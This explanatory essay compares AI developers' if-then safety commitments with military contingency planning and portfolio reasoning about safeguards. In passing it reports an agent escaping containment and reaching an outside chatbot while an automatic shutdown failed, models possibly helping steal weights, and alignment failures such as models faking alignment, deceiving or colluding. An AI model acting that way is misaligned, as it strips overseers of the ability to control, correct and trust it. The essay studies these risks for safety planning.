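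A frontier developer has no comparable capital rule. If it rehearsed the March scenario, its executives would know that they might need to use a restricted model to search for flaws after a theft. Unless they also authorized someone to approve that search, the engineers would still wait three days for permission.

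## How do military planners prepare for simultaneous crises?

Military planners write alternatives to their main plan in advance, and decide who will choose between them and on what information. They also check whether two plans rely on the same forces. This kind of preparation is meant to prevent delays like the one in the March scenario, where engineers waited three days for permission to use a restricted model. Germany's 1914 plan for a two-front war shows the risk of preparing one response in great detail with no alternative ready.

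### August 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and doubted that it could beat both, so its General Staff planned to fight them one after the other. Under the Schlieffen Plan, seven of Germany's eight armies would attack France, most of them through neutral Belgium, and defeat the French about forty days after mobilising. They would then travel by rail to face Russia, which the planners expected to be slow to assemble its army. As an if-then commitment, the plan had the strange result that if war with Russia came, Germany would attack France.

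On 1 August 1914, just after Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered mobilisation, a telegram from his ambassador in London suggested that if Germany didn't attack France, Britain would keep France out of the war. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east instead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to prepare, and an improvised one would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men without supplies. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 280 trains, according to Peter Tsouras's popular account for HistoryNet.

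Moltke also objected that France was already mobilising and would be behind the army if it marched east. He and the Kaiser agreed to finish the planned deployment and move troops east afterwards. Late that night Britain's king told the Kaiser that there was no such offer, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

The plan was too rigid to take advantage of the good news, which turned out to be false. If the army had been able to turn around in an hour, the Kaiser might have left the French border almost undefended because of a misunderstanding. A safety framework needs some of the same resistance to bad information. OpenAI's competitor clause provides this by requiring the company to rigorously confirm what a rival has done before adjusting its own safeguards.

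### Was the plan really so rigid?

Historians disagree about how far Germany's war plans let the military encroach on diplomacy before the First World War. *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914* argues that the detailed workings of the Schlieffen Plan helped the military do so, and describes the plan with the phrase "war by timetable", the title of A. J. P. Taylor's book on how the war began. Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), in 1914-1918-online, agrees that the fixation on detail cost Germany flexibility. The General Staff had once kept a separate plan for a large deployment against Russia, but Moltke cancelled it in 1913, so in effect Germany could no longer fight Russia without fighting France first. Stein adds that political leaders had explicitly approved the army's plans, so the generals had not simply imposed them.

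Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway department, was outraged when he learned after the war what Moltke had said. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (1925), he argued that the railways could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. Tsouras believes him and points out that the department practised rerouting trains every year. Tsouras also writes that a carefully prepared eastern plan still existed in 1914, which is hard to reconcile with the cancellation Stein describes. Staabs was defending his old department, and soldiers who arrive by train still need supplies and orders. But Moltke answered the Kaiser without asking the railway staff what they could do.

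In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that timetables overwhelmed the politicians. He is astonished by how little attention governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. He also argues that diplomacy and the approach of war can't be separated, because the danger of war pushes states to compromise.

The Schlieffen Plan also changed more than its reputation suggests. *Pre-war Military Planning* (Seligmann, 2019) describes research showing that Schlieffen tested many ideas and settled on an all-out attack on France only after Japan had defeated Russia in 1905. One historian, Terence Zuber, denies that Schlieffen's famous memorandum was a war plan. It called for 96 divisions in the west when Germany had 72, and Zuber thinks Schlieffen wrote it to get the other 24. Few historians accept Zuber's main conclusions.

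By about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise faster, which undermined the plan to defeat France first and then turn east. As precautions, Moltke strengthened the fortifications in East Prussia and kept the Netherlands out of the plan so that a blockaded Germany could import goods through Dutch ports. Seligmann considers changes like these sensible insurance against a long war, but they also made a quick victory over France harder. The General Staff never worked out the eastern half of the plan.

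### Branches, sequels and decision points

A branch is an alternative plan for use during an operation if circumstances change. The eastern deployment that Moltke cancelled would have been a branch. A sequel is a plan for what comes after the operation, depending on how it ends. The US military's manual *Joint Planning* describes contingency plans as branches and sequels to the campaign plans that direct the military's daily work.

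A decision point is a moment when a commander must choose between such alternatives. Planners try to specify beforehand what the commander will need to know by then. *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander’s Critical Information Requirements* (2020), which summarises a military paper on the subject, connects this information to carrying out branches and sequels. It also warns that supporting well-defined decisions is too narrow a purpose, because commanders need information that helps them notice when the problem has changed.

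A developer that has restricted a dangerous model could use the same structure:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Main plan | Only a few testers may use the model until its safeguards are ready |
| Branch | If someone steals the weights, a named team uses the model to search for software flaws |
| Decision point | Within 12 hours of confirming the theft |
| Information needed | Which version the thieves took, and what it can do |
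| Person who decides | The head of security, or a named deputy |
| Sequel | Once the safeguards are ready, safety research restarts first and the largest training run last |

The branch would have saved the three days in the March scenario. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule much like the first half of the sequel, but only after it had stopped the work.

Branches take effort to write and more effort to keep current, so no organisation can have one for every possibility. A developer also shouldn't make branches too easy to trigger. If an unconfirmed report of a theft were enough to lift the restrictions, an attacker could widen access to the model by faking a report.

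### Finding the assumption that matters

Assumption-based planning is a way to choose which alternatives are worth preparing. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book by James Dewar, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Estimating how likely a plan is to succeed is not the purpose of the method, Dewar explains. Its purpose is to make planners face their uncertainties honestly, in five steps:

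1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption may be failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. A newsletter essay also called *Assumption-Based Planning* takes this test from Dewar's work. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false. Mind Tools, a management training site, gives the example of a plan that depends on a specific date.

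Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, an assumption that could fail. The intelligence reports of 1910 were a sign that it might, and Moltke's fortifications were a hedge against that, though a small one given how much Germany relied on the assumption.

Safety frameworks often depend on a similar assumption, that the weights will still be secure when the model crosses a capability threshold. This assumption is load-bearing because deployment safeguards don't stop someone who has a stolen copy. It is vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, dishonest employees and, as the Hugging Face breach suggests, the models themselves. It also depends on timing, since a model might cross the threshold before the company finishes its security work.

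| Tool | What a developer could do about the weights |
|---|---|
| Signposts | Watch for unexplained transfers of large files, for thefts at other companies by methods that would work here, and for forecasts that the model will cross the threshold before the security work ends |
| Shaping actions | Keep fewer copies, limit how fast data can leave the servers, and finish the security work before the last stage of training |
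| Hedging actions | Store test results where an intruder can't alter them, agree with the authorities on whom to warn, and authorise the team that would search for flaws |

Signposts and shaping actions work better together. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes, less than the half-hour that OpenAI set as its target for raising an alert about a misbehaving agent. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a shaping action, would lengthen the theft to more than 18 days and give security staff time to notice a signpost and stop the transfer.

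Some signposts appear too late to be useful. If better security takes nine months to build and the model is forecast to cross the threshold in three, the company can no longer make the assumption true on the original schedule. It can hedge or delay the model by six months.

A developer could complete all five steps for each of its assumptions and still be unprepared for a joint event, because a hedge can have its own load-bearing assumption. Searching for flaws after a theft depends on the government allowing the developer to run the model, and the inspection order in the March scenario made that assumption false. The developer would therefore need to apply the method to its hedges too. It could tell officials about the planned search in advance and ask them to exempt the search from any order to stop.

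### Several plans, one set of ships

Even a good branch is useless if the people or equipment it needs are busy elsewhere, as the ten safety reviewers were when a breach and a capability trigger coincided. Armed forces have this problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a navy has six aircraft carriers ready to sail and three war plans. One plan needs four carriers in the Pacific, another needs three in the Middle East, and the third needs two in the Atlantic. Planners who reviewed each plan separately could approve all three, even though together they need nine carriers.

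| Wars at the same time | Carriers needed | Carriers available |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific and Middle East | 7 | 6 |
| Pacific and Atlantic | 6 | 6 |
| Middle East and Atlantic | 5 | 6 |
| All three | 9 | 6 |

The navy can manage two of the three pairs, although one breakdown would leave it short in one of them. Nobody would discover this by improving each plan separately. Someone has to add up what all the plans need and decide in advance which one gets the ships first. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, American planners are supposed to do this by coordinating resources, timelines, decision points and authority across the military's commands.

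Equipment that is free may also be in the wrong place. In *Simultaneity*, an opinion article for the Ronald Reagan Institute, Montgomery points out that strike aircraft set up for a war in the Pacific are of little use in Europe until the air force has spent days moving them. He finds that the shortage depends on which wars coincide. Wars with China and Russia would stretch the navy and air force across opposite hemispheres. Wars with China and Iran would draw on the same carriers, air defences and precision missiles, and wars with China and North Korea would concentrate demand for missile defence in one region.

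When Montgomery wrote in 2026, the United States was at war with Iran and had sent three carrier groups to the Middle East, which he describes as essentially all the carrier aviation it could deploy. The acting Navy secretary confirmed that arms deliveries to Taiwan were late because American forces needed the munitions against Iran. The United States was therefore using up missiles meant to deter China, and factories could not replace them quickly.

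### From two wars to one

The United States has had an explicit standard for simultaneous conflicts since 1993, when the Clinton administration's Bottom-Up Review sized the armed forces to "fight and win two major regional conflicts" at the same time. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the review with stating how many forces each conflict would require and explaining how it derived those numbers. Critics attacked the standard, but it lasted because it let the country fight in one region without being defenceless elsewhere.

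Later strategies moved to "one war plus", a force that could fight one major war and handle something less demanding in another region. The Trump administration published the current strategy on 23 January 2026 (McBrien, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*). The *National Defense Strategy*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), has a section on the "simultaneity problem", the possibility that several opponents act together "in a coordinated or opportunistic fashion". Its solution is for allies to take the lead in the second war. If American forces were fighting China, for example, Europe would lead its own defense against Russia.

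Safety frameworks should also account for opportunistic crises, which become more likely when an earlier crisis ties up the defenders. For example, a hacker who reads that a developer's security team is investigating a breach has a reason to attack that week.

The published standard has also become harder to check. CSIS calculates that the reviews once averaged 86 pages and that the public versions now average 18, partly because Congress asked for a classified document in which officials could be more candid about trade-offs. The 2026 strategy doesn't discuss the size or structure of the forces. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell whether allies could handle a second war, even if everyone agrees that they should. Anthropic's redacted evidence about the pace of its research leaves outsiders in a similar position.

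In July 2024 a bipartisan congressional commission reviewing the previous strategy warned that the United States was unprepared for a war across several regions, according to Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). CSIS quotes the commission's conclusion that the one-war-plus model did not sufficiently account for "the very real threat of simultaneous conflict". According to Montgomery, a House committee on China found that the United States and Taiwan would run low on critical munitions within days if a war over the island began. The navy has 293 ships, against a goal of 381 crewed ships and 134 large uncrewed vessels.

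Returning to the two-war standard would be expensive. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, criticises several proposals to return to it when the national debt is $36 trillion and annual interest may exceed $1 trillion. Hoffman argues for ranking the military's missions by priority instead. Ranking missions is a reasonable response to a limited budget, but as CSIS observes, planning for only one major war doesn't guarantee that only one will happen.

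Relying on allies has a timing problem. European countries are spending more, but Montgomery estimates that it takes five to ten years to turn money into usable forces, and the United States is already withdrawing some of its own. He wants further withdrawals to depend on what allies have shown they can do, not on a political timetable. This is an if-then commitment that would also suit AI developers. A company that plans to drop a safeguard because it expects a regulator or the rest of the industry to provide the protection could keep the safeguard until they do.

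### What a company can't copy

A president can move ships from one region to another, but nobody can order one AI developer's security staff to help a competitor. Having a single commander is not enough, though. The German emperor was the only person who coordinated the army, navy and government, and Stein concludes that the job overwhelmed him. Britain's army and navy presented incompatible plans to the same meeting of ministers in August 1911, and Seligmann finds that the government did little to reconcile them. A chief executive with separate plans for security, safety and legal compliance could easily end up in the same position.

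Armies also keep large reserves. CSIS counts 761,500 people in the American reserves and National Guard, more than one for every two on active duty. An AI company would have to pay specialists to be available for an emergency that might not come, while its rivals had theirs working on the next model. It can reassign people, as Anthropic did with some of its product engineers, but it can't assume they already know how to investigate a theft.

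Some of the most useful responses to a joint event also require powers that only governments have. A developer can tell a software company about a dangerous flaw but can't force the company to fix it, and it has no right to seize a server in another country that holds its stolen weights. It also has no equivalent of military allies. Under the American strategy, the second war is left to countries that have a treaty obligation and their own reasons to fight, whereas a rival developer might gain customers from the crisis.

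The largest difference is that AI companies help create the danger they are planning for. A developer can avoid some emergencies by delaying training of the model that would cause them, while an army can't prevent an invasion by cancelling its own exercises. Armed forces sometimes contribute to the dangers they face too. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz expanded the German navy from 1898 to extract concessions from Britain, and British naval intelligence responded by treating Germany as its main future opponent. German planners then had to prepare for a war that their own ships had made more likely. In a 1913 war game, the British side destroyed the German fleet, but the German navy never produced another plan. It could also have built fewer ships, just as a developer without enough staff for two emergencies can postpone its next model until it has them.

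## What would a portfolio of safety measures add?

A portfolio of safety measures would give a developer some protection already working when several things go wrong at once. Under an if-then commitment, the developer delays much of the work until a trigger is met. This saves money in quiet periods, but two simultaneous emergencies can then need the same staff, computing power and permissions, none of which have been set aside. A developer that takes a portfolio approach chooses measures for how well they work together across many possible futures, and accepts that it will never need some of them.

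Investors reason the same way. Someone who owns shares in an umbrella maker and a sunscreen maker earns less in a wet year than someone who owns only umbrella shares, but still has something left after a dry year. Adding shares in a raincoat maker would help much less, however well run the company is, because it does badly in the same years as the umbrella maker.

### No-regrets moves, options and big bets

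*Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) sorts a company's possible actions into three groups. No-regrets moves pay off whatever happens. Options, such as a pilot trial before a product launch, cost a little now and let the company do more later. Big bets pay off well in some futures and lose heavily in others. The paper's advice was about profits, but safety measures can be sorted into the same groups.

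| Group | Example for a developer | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| No-regrets move | Keep tamper-proof records of who used the model weights | After a theft, an attempt at sabotage or a regulator's inquiry |
| Option | Pay outside biosecurity testers to be available at short notice | If a model suddenly improves at biology |
| Big bet | Move all research onto isolated networks | If a well-resourced state tries to steal the weights; otherwise it mostly slows the work |

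An option is only worth having if the developer can use it during the emergency. For example, on-call testers may arrive too late if several developers need them in the same month.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for building a mix of measures without first agreeing on a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run a plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan and test it again.

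RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California that had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Of the six uncertain factors they varied, three explained the failures: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and the climate affected imported water more than expected. The plan failed only when all three happened together.

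| Plan | Failures in 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Original plan | About 120 |
| Original plan, with a check every five years and corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large | About 30 |
| The same checks, plus more recycling and more water stored from wet years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these plans. That plan's five-yearly check is an if-then commitment, and it accounts for most of the improvement, so a portfolio can include such commitments instead of replacing them. But water shortages develop over decades. If a joint event could begin and end between two checks, the standing measures would have to provide much more of the protection.

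*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. It warns against preparing only for the most likely crisis. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

The researchers rated 13 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis against scenarios involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. They then ranked the capabilities under five rules, such as counting only those that help without backfiring, or only those that have no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, so a government might be able to start preparing before it agrees on how much risk to accept. But under the rule that counted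 only capabilities that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent.

This small pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities the team had listed, and nobody rated any of the 13 more than twice. But it also found a possible limit to the portfolio approach. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a gap in any one would ruin the response, however strong the others were. If each of the 12 worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would all work at once only 54 percent of the time.

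### Choosing the plan with the smallest regret

A developer still needs a rule for choosing between mixes. One candidate is minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to rank 100 climate policies, each of which is the best under a different model of the climate and the economy.

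Suppose a developer can choose among three plans. Under a single-trigger rule, it does little until a capability test requires more. The portfolio adds some standing measures to that rule, such as spare staff and isolated test servers. Under maximum precaution, the developer applies its strictest safeguards all the time. The figures below are illustrative losses that include harm and the cost of the safeguards.

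| Plan | Quiet | Capability jump | Breach | All at once | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trigger rule | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Portfolio | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Maximum precaution | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The lowest losses in the four states are 1, 3, 5 and 8, and an option's regret is how far its loss exceeds the lowest loss in that state. The single-trigger rule's largest regret is 20 − 8 = 12, when everything happens at once. The other two options have their largest regrets in the quiet state, 4 − 1 = 3 for the portfolio and 8 − 1 = 7 for maximum precaution. The portfolio is therefore the minimax-regret choice. A developer that cared only about its largest possible loss would choose maximum precaution, which loses at most 8, compared with 9 for the portfolio.

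Neither rule uses probabilities. That is convenient when nobody knows them, but it means that the portfolio wins even if a joint event is extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that the capability jump has a 15 percent chance, the breach has a 10 percent chance, and the joint state has a chance of *p*. The quiet state then has a chance of 0.75 − *p*, and the expected losses are:

- **Single-trigger rule:** 1 × (0.75 − *p*) + 3 × 0.15 + 8 × 0.10 + 20*p* = 2.0 + 19*p*
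- **Portfolio:** 4 × (0.75 − *p*) + 4 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.10 + 9*p* = 4.1 + 5*p*

The two expected losses are equal when 14*p* = 2.1, or *p* = 15 percent. The portfolio has the lower expected loss only if the joint state is more than 15 percent likely. In the earlier illustration with a common cause, two or more events coincided in only 8.5 percent of quarters, so someone who believed both sets of numbers and cared only about the average loss would do better to keep the single-trigger rule.

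The answer is sensitive to the losses, though:

| Change to the example | The portfolio wins if the joint state is likelier than |
|---|---|
| No change | 15% |
| Portfolio loses 3 in the quiet state instead of 4 | 10.4% |
| Portfolio loses 2 in the quiet state | 5% |
| Single-trigger rule loses 50 in the joint state instead of 20 | 4.8% |
| Single-trigger rule loses 100 in the joint state | 2.2% |

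A developer may therefore learn more by finding out how cheaply it can run its standing measures than by arguing about the exact probability of a joint event.

Another drawback of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change which plan it selects. Suppose the developer adds the option of shutting down, with a loss of 0 in the joint state and 30 in every other state. The rule would never select this option, because its largest regret is 29. But it lowers the best possible loss in the joint state from 8 to 0, which raises the portfolio's largest regret to 9 and maximum precaution's to 8. The rule now selects maximum precaution. Executives could therefore influence the result by deciding which plans to compare.

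### Safeguards that fail together

Diversification can also lead a developer to overestimate its safety. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, they fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. But suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures, or 2 percentage points of the 10, come from a cause that disables both. The remaining 8 points are independent and coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 percent of the time, so the safeguards fail together about 2.6 percent of the time.

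Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the chance of total failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent if all three were independent. If they share the cause, the chance falls only from 2.6 percent to just under 2.1 percent, and adding more safeguards could not bring it below 2 percent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared causes of this kind among alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Five conditions threatened all three:

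- extreme or sudden gains in capability;
- models that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training that makes a model misbehave much more broadly;
- tasks that are about as hard to check as to do;
- models that apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

A capability jump could therefore trigger a commitment and weaken several of the safeguards that the commitment relies on.

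Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering involves identifying and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only the last condition on the list clearly threatened both techniques. But researchers don't yet know whether debate works in practice or combines well with current training.

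The analysis is exploratory, and its text and summary table don't always agree. For example, according to the text, AI systems working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude, but the table lists neither problem for that technique. Two techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, since a deceptive model might fool only one of them. The comparison shows where to look for correlated failures but doesn't measure how often they would happen.

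Their advice about what to add to a mix is still sound. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time. If it adds one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, both will fail together 5 percent of the time. Adding a much worse safeguard that fails 20 percent of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce this to 2 percent.

### When one outcome is permanent

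Averages make sense when gains can make up for losses. In the table, the single-trigger rule saves 3 more than the portfolio in each quiet period and loses 11 more in the joint state, so the savings from four quiet periods more than offset one joint event. Those savings can't offset a catastrophe that nobody recovers from, so averages don't suit that case.

An average can look excellent even when disaster is likely. Suppose each new generation of models has a 90 percent chance of tripling the benefits of AI and a 10 percent chance of ending in permanent disaster. The average benefit grows 2.7-fold per generation, or about 20,000-fold over ten. But the chance of getting through all ten without a disaster is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 percent.

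A developer could first limit the chance of a permanent disaster, then use averages only to choose among plans that stay within the limit. If it instead used averages alone and assigned the disaster a huge loss, the choice would depend on a number that nobody knows how to set. Suppose a joint event has an 8.5 percent chance of happening, and would become irrecoverable 30 percent of the time under the single-trigger rule but 5 percent of the time under the portfolio. The overall chances of an irrecoverable event are about 2.6 percent and 0.4 percent, so a limit of 1 percent would rule out the single-trigger rule and allow the portfolio.

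A developer that stays within its limit can't stop a rival from causing the disaster that the limit is meant to prevent. Anthropic makes this argument against pausing unilaterally, and it means that the strictest plan may not be the safest. Still, some mistakes are clearly harder to undo than others, since a company can release a delayed model later but can't recall stolen weights.

Insurance against the worst outcomes might also be narrower than it sounds. Mengesha and colleagues found only one family of capabilities that was needed only in the existential scenarios: the ability to contain models, the computing power and infrastructure they use, and their deployment.

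### What developers already have

Anthropic (2026) publishes many of its standing measures as nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It hopes public target dates will act as a "forcing function" and help its departments work together. The table combines the Roadmap with *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
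|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how keeping customer data could help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no new public goal followed |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
| Study an isolated research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
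| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of its models' principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Unfinished |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Unfinished |
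| Strengthen security in many areas | 1 July 2027 | Unfinished; now also covers data centres |

This is a respectable record for eight months. The jailbreak project could be especially useful if several uncertainties resolved at once. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best outside tester in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. If a breach kept the safety staff busy, the company could still test its safeguards quickly.

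The isolated research environment shows how an option can prove useful. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, after building prototypes, it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had delayed the study by four and a half months to put more resources into its broader security goal. The delay was reasonable, but it shows that standing measures compete for resources with each other as well as with new products.

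The timing is more worrying. Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as early as the start of 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, seven weeks before the target date for two of the unfinished goals and more than seven months before the date for the security goal. Because the announcement rested partly on forecasts, the company may still finish some of this work before the models it is worried about arrive.

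The Roadmap also isn't quite a portfolio, because Anthropic explains what each goal is for but not how the measures would perform together if, for example, a theft and a capability jump coincided. Anthropic can also revise the goals, and Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because the company can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

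Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, the principle of using several protections so that the others can still prevent harm if one fails. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: controls on who can use a model, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. If each layer failed 10 percent of the time and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But all four protect Anthropic's own service, so someone who stole the model's weights would bypass them all.

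OpenAI's defences in September 2026 were better diversified in this respect, because its monitoring still worked after an agent got past the controls on internet access.

### Who pays?

The developer pays for most standing measures, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a measure costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $40 million a year in expected harm, of which only $4 million would fall on the company. The measure is worth having, but the company would lose $6 million a year by adopting it. A rival could save the $10 million and still get some of the protection.

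Mengesha expects this mismatch to produce too little investment in coping with shocks. Companies gain from moving quickly, while those that slow down, limit their products or keep staff on standby bear the burden of resilience. Monitoring systems also need constant funding. Without it, they become occasional check-ins that give little warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its Roadmap goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

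The resources that safety measures use are easiest to see when nothing is going wrong. When OpenAI ran short of computing power in September, an executive looking for spare capacity could have seen that cutting its monitoring would free some immediately, but nobody could have known which incidents the monitoring would catch the following month.

Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the techniques with a high "safety tax", those that are expensive or make a system less capable, because these projects face less pressure to keep up with rivals. A government could also pay for testers and secure laboratories that several developers share. It would have to fund enough of them to handle emergencies at several developers in the same month, and keep paying through the years when most of them were idle.

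## Can if-then commitments be rewritten to cover joint events?

Developers can rewrite if-then commitments to cover many joint events without adding a separate clause for each combination. Setting a default for situations the commitments don't describe, and deciding in advance which duties come first, would help a great deal. Other changes are harder because they require spare staff and computing power, or cooperation from rivals.

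| Repair | What it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers for thefts and other incidents | Gaps, and uncertainty about which event came first | More false alarms |
| Compound triggers | Gaps | May apply too rarely |
| A priority rule | Conflicting clauses | Can block a sensible exception |
| Early-warning margins | Models that overshoot a threshold | Safeguards that the company pays for sooner, or never needs |
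| Reserved staff and computing power | Two emergencies that need the same resources | Resources that could have gone into products |
| A named person who can halt work | Slow or disputed decisions | Mistaken halts |
| Agreements among developers | Pressure from rivals | Legal risk, and promises that are hard to verify |
| Drills | Faults that nobody can see on paper | Interrupted work |

### Thefts, conflicts and the order of events

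A trigger for theft could treat a stolen model like one the company released without safeguards. The company would have to establish what the stolen version can do and warn anyone who might have to deal with the consequences. The trigger should also apply when the company can't rule out a theft, since a skilled intruder may erase the evidence. Clearing 20 suspicious transfers a year, at two days each, would take security staff 40 days.

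With this trigger, the company doesn't need to know which event came first. It may never learn whether its model crossed a threshold before or after the theft, but it can test the stolen version if it kept a copy.

A priority rule could require the company to follow the more protective duty when duties conflict, and bar it from using a permission to relax its safeguards while it is still responding to another event. Under this rule, if thieves broke into OpenAI in the same week that a rival released a poorly safeguarded model, OpenAI would have to re-examine its own safeguards before it could consider weakening them.

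The rule is less helpful when both duties are protective, such as deleting the weights after a theft and keeping them for investigators. A framework has to settle such cases individually, for example by requiring one sealed copy on a computer with no network connection. It should also name the defensive work it permits, such as the search for software flaws in the March scenario. A general exception for "defensive" work would be easy to abuse, because a company can describe almost any release that way.

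### Earlier triggers and spare capacity

An early-warning margin puts the trigger below the dangerous level so that the company has time to respond. Suppose effective compute can quadruple between tests, an unnoticed improvement in training can double it, and it will triple while engineers build the safeguards. The trigger then has to be at 1 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3), or one twenty-fourth, of the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 margin put it at one-sixth. If the company tested after every doubling instead, one-twelfth would be enough.

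Frequent tests also help catch abilities that appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that one important ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risks might change over a threefold increase or less. It therefore calls Anthropic's fourfold interval between tests potentially unsafe. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* adds that a small team of testers cannot draw out everything that internet users will after release, which is another reason to set thresholds low.

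A few spare reviewers can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, ten reviewers needed eight weeks to handle a capability trigger and a breach, because each job took a team of six. With two more reviewers, they could do both jobs at once and finish in four weeks. Between emergencies, the extra reviewers could do ordinary safety work, as long as nobody comes to depend on them for it.

The company could likewise use its reserved computers for experiments it can stop immediately. Without a firm rule, customer demand would probably use up the reserve.

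### Who can stop the work?

OpenAI's September incident showed that a company can detect a problem promptly and still be slow to stop it. After an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, a person acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is five times the half-hour OpenAI had allowed in August for deciding on its most serious alerts.

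A framework can shorten such delays by naming one person who may halt any run or service without asking anyone, and deputies who can act if that person is asleep or busy with another emergency. It makes sense to let one person halt the work but require several to restart it, because a mistaken halt usually costs money, while a mistaken restart could cause irreversible harm. The exception is work that protects people, such as a search for flaws after a theft, which can be dangerous to halt.

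Drills would show whether the halt works. A useful drill might stage a pretend theft in the morning and a failed capability test an hour later, then require staff to shut down a real training run. If OpenAI had run such a drill in August with the same automatic shutdown, it might have found the fault before it mattered.

### Could developers stop together?

The strongest reason for relaxing safeguards is that a rival hasn't adopted them, and an agreement among developers would remove that reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for something similar, urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.

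They disagree about how to do it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed a statement supporting coordination because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one.

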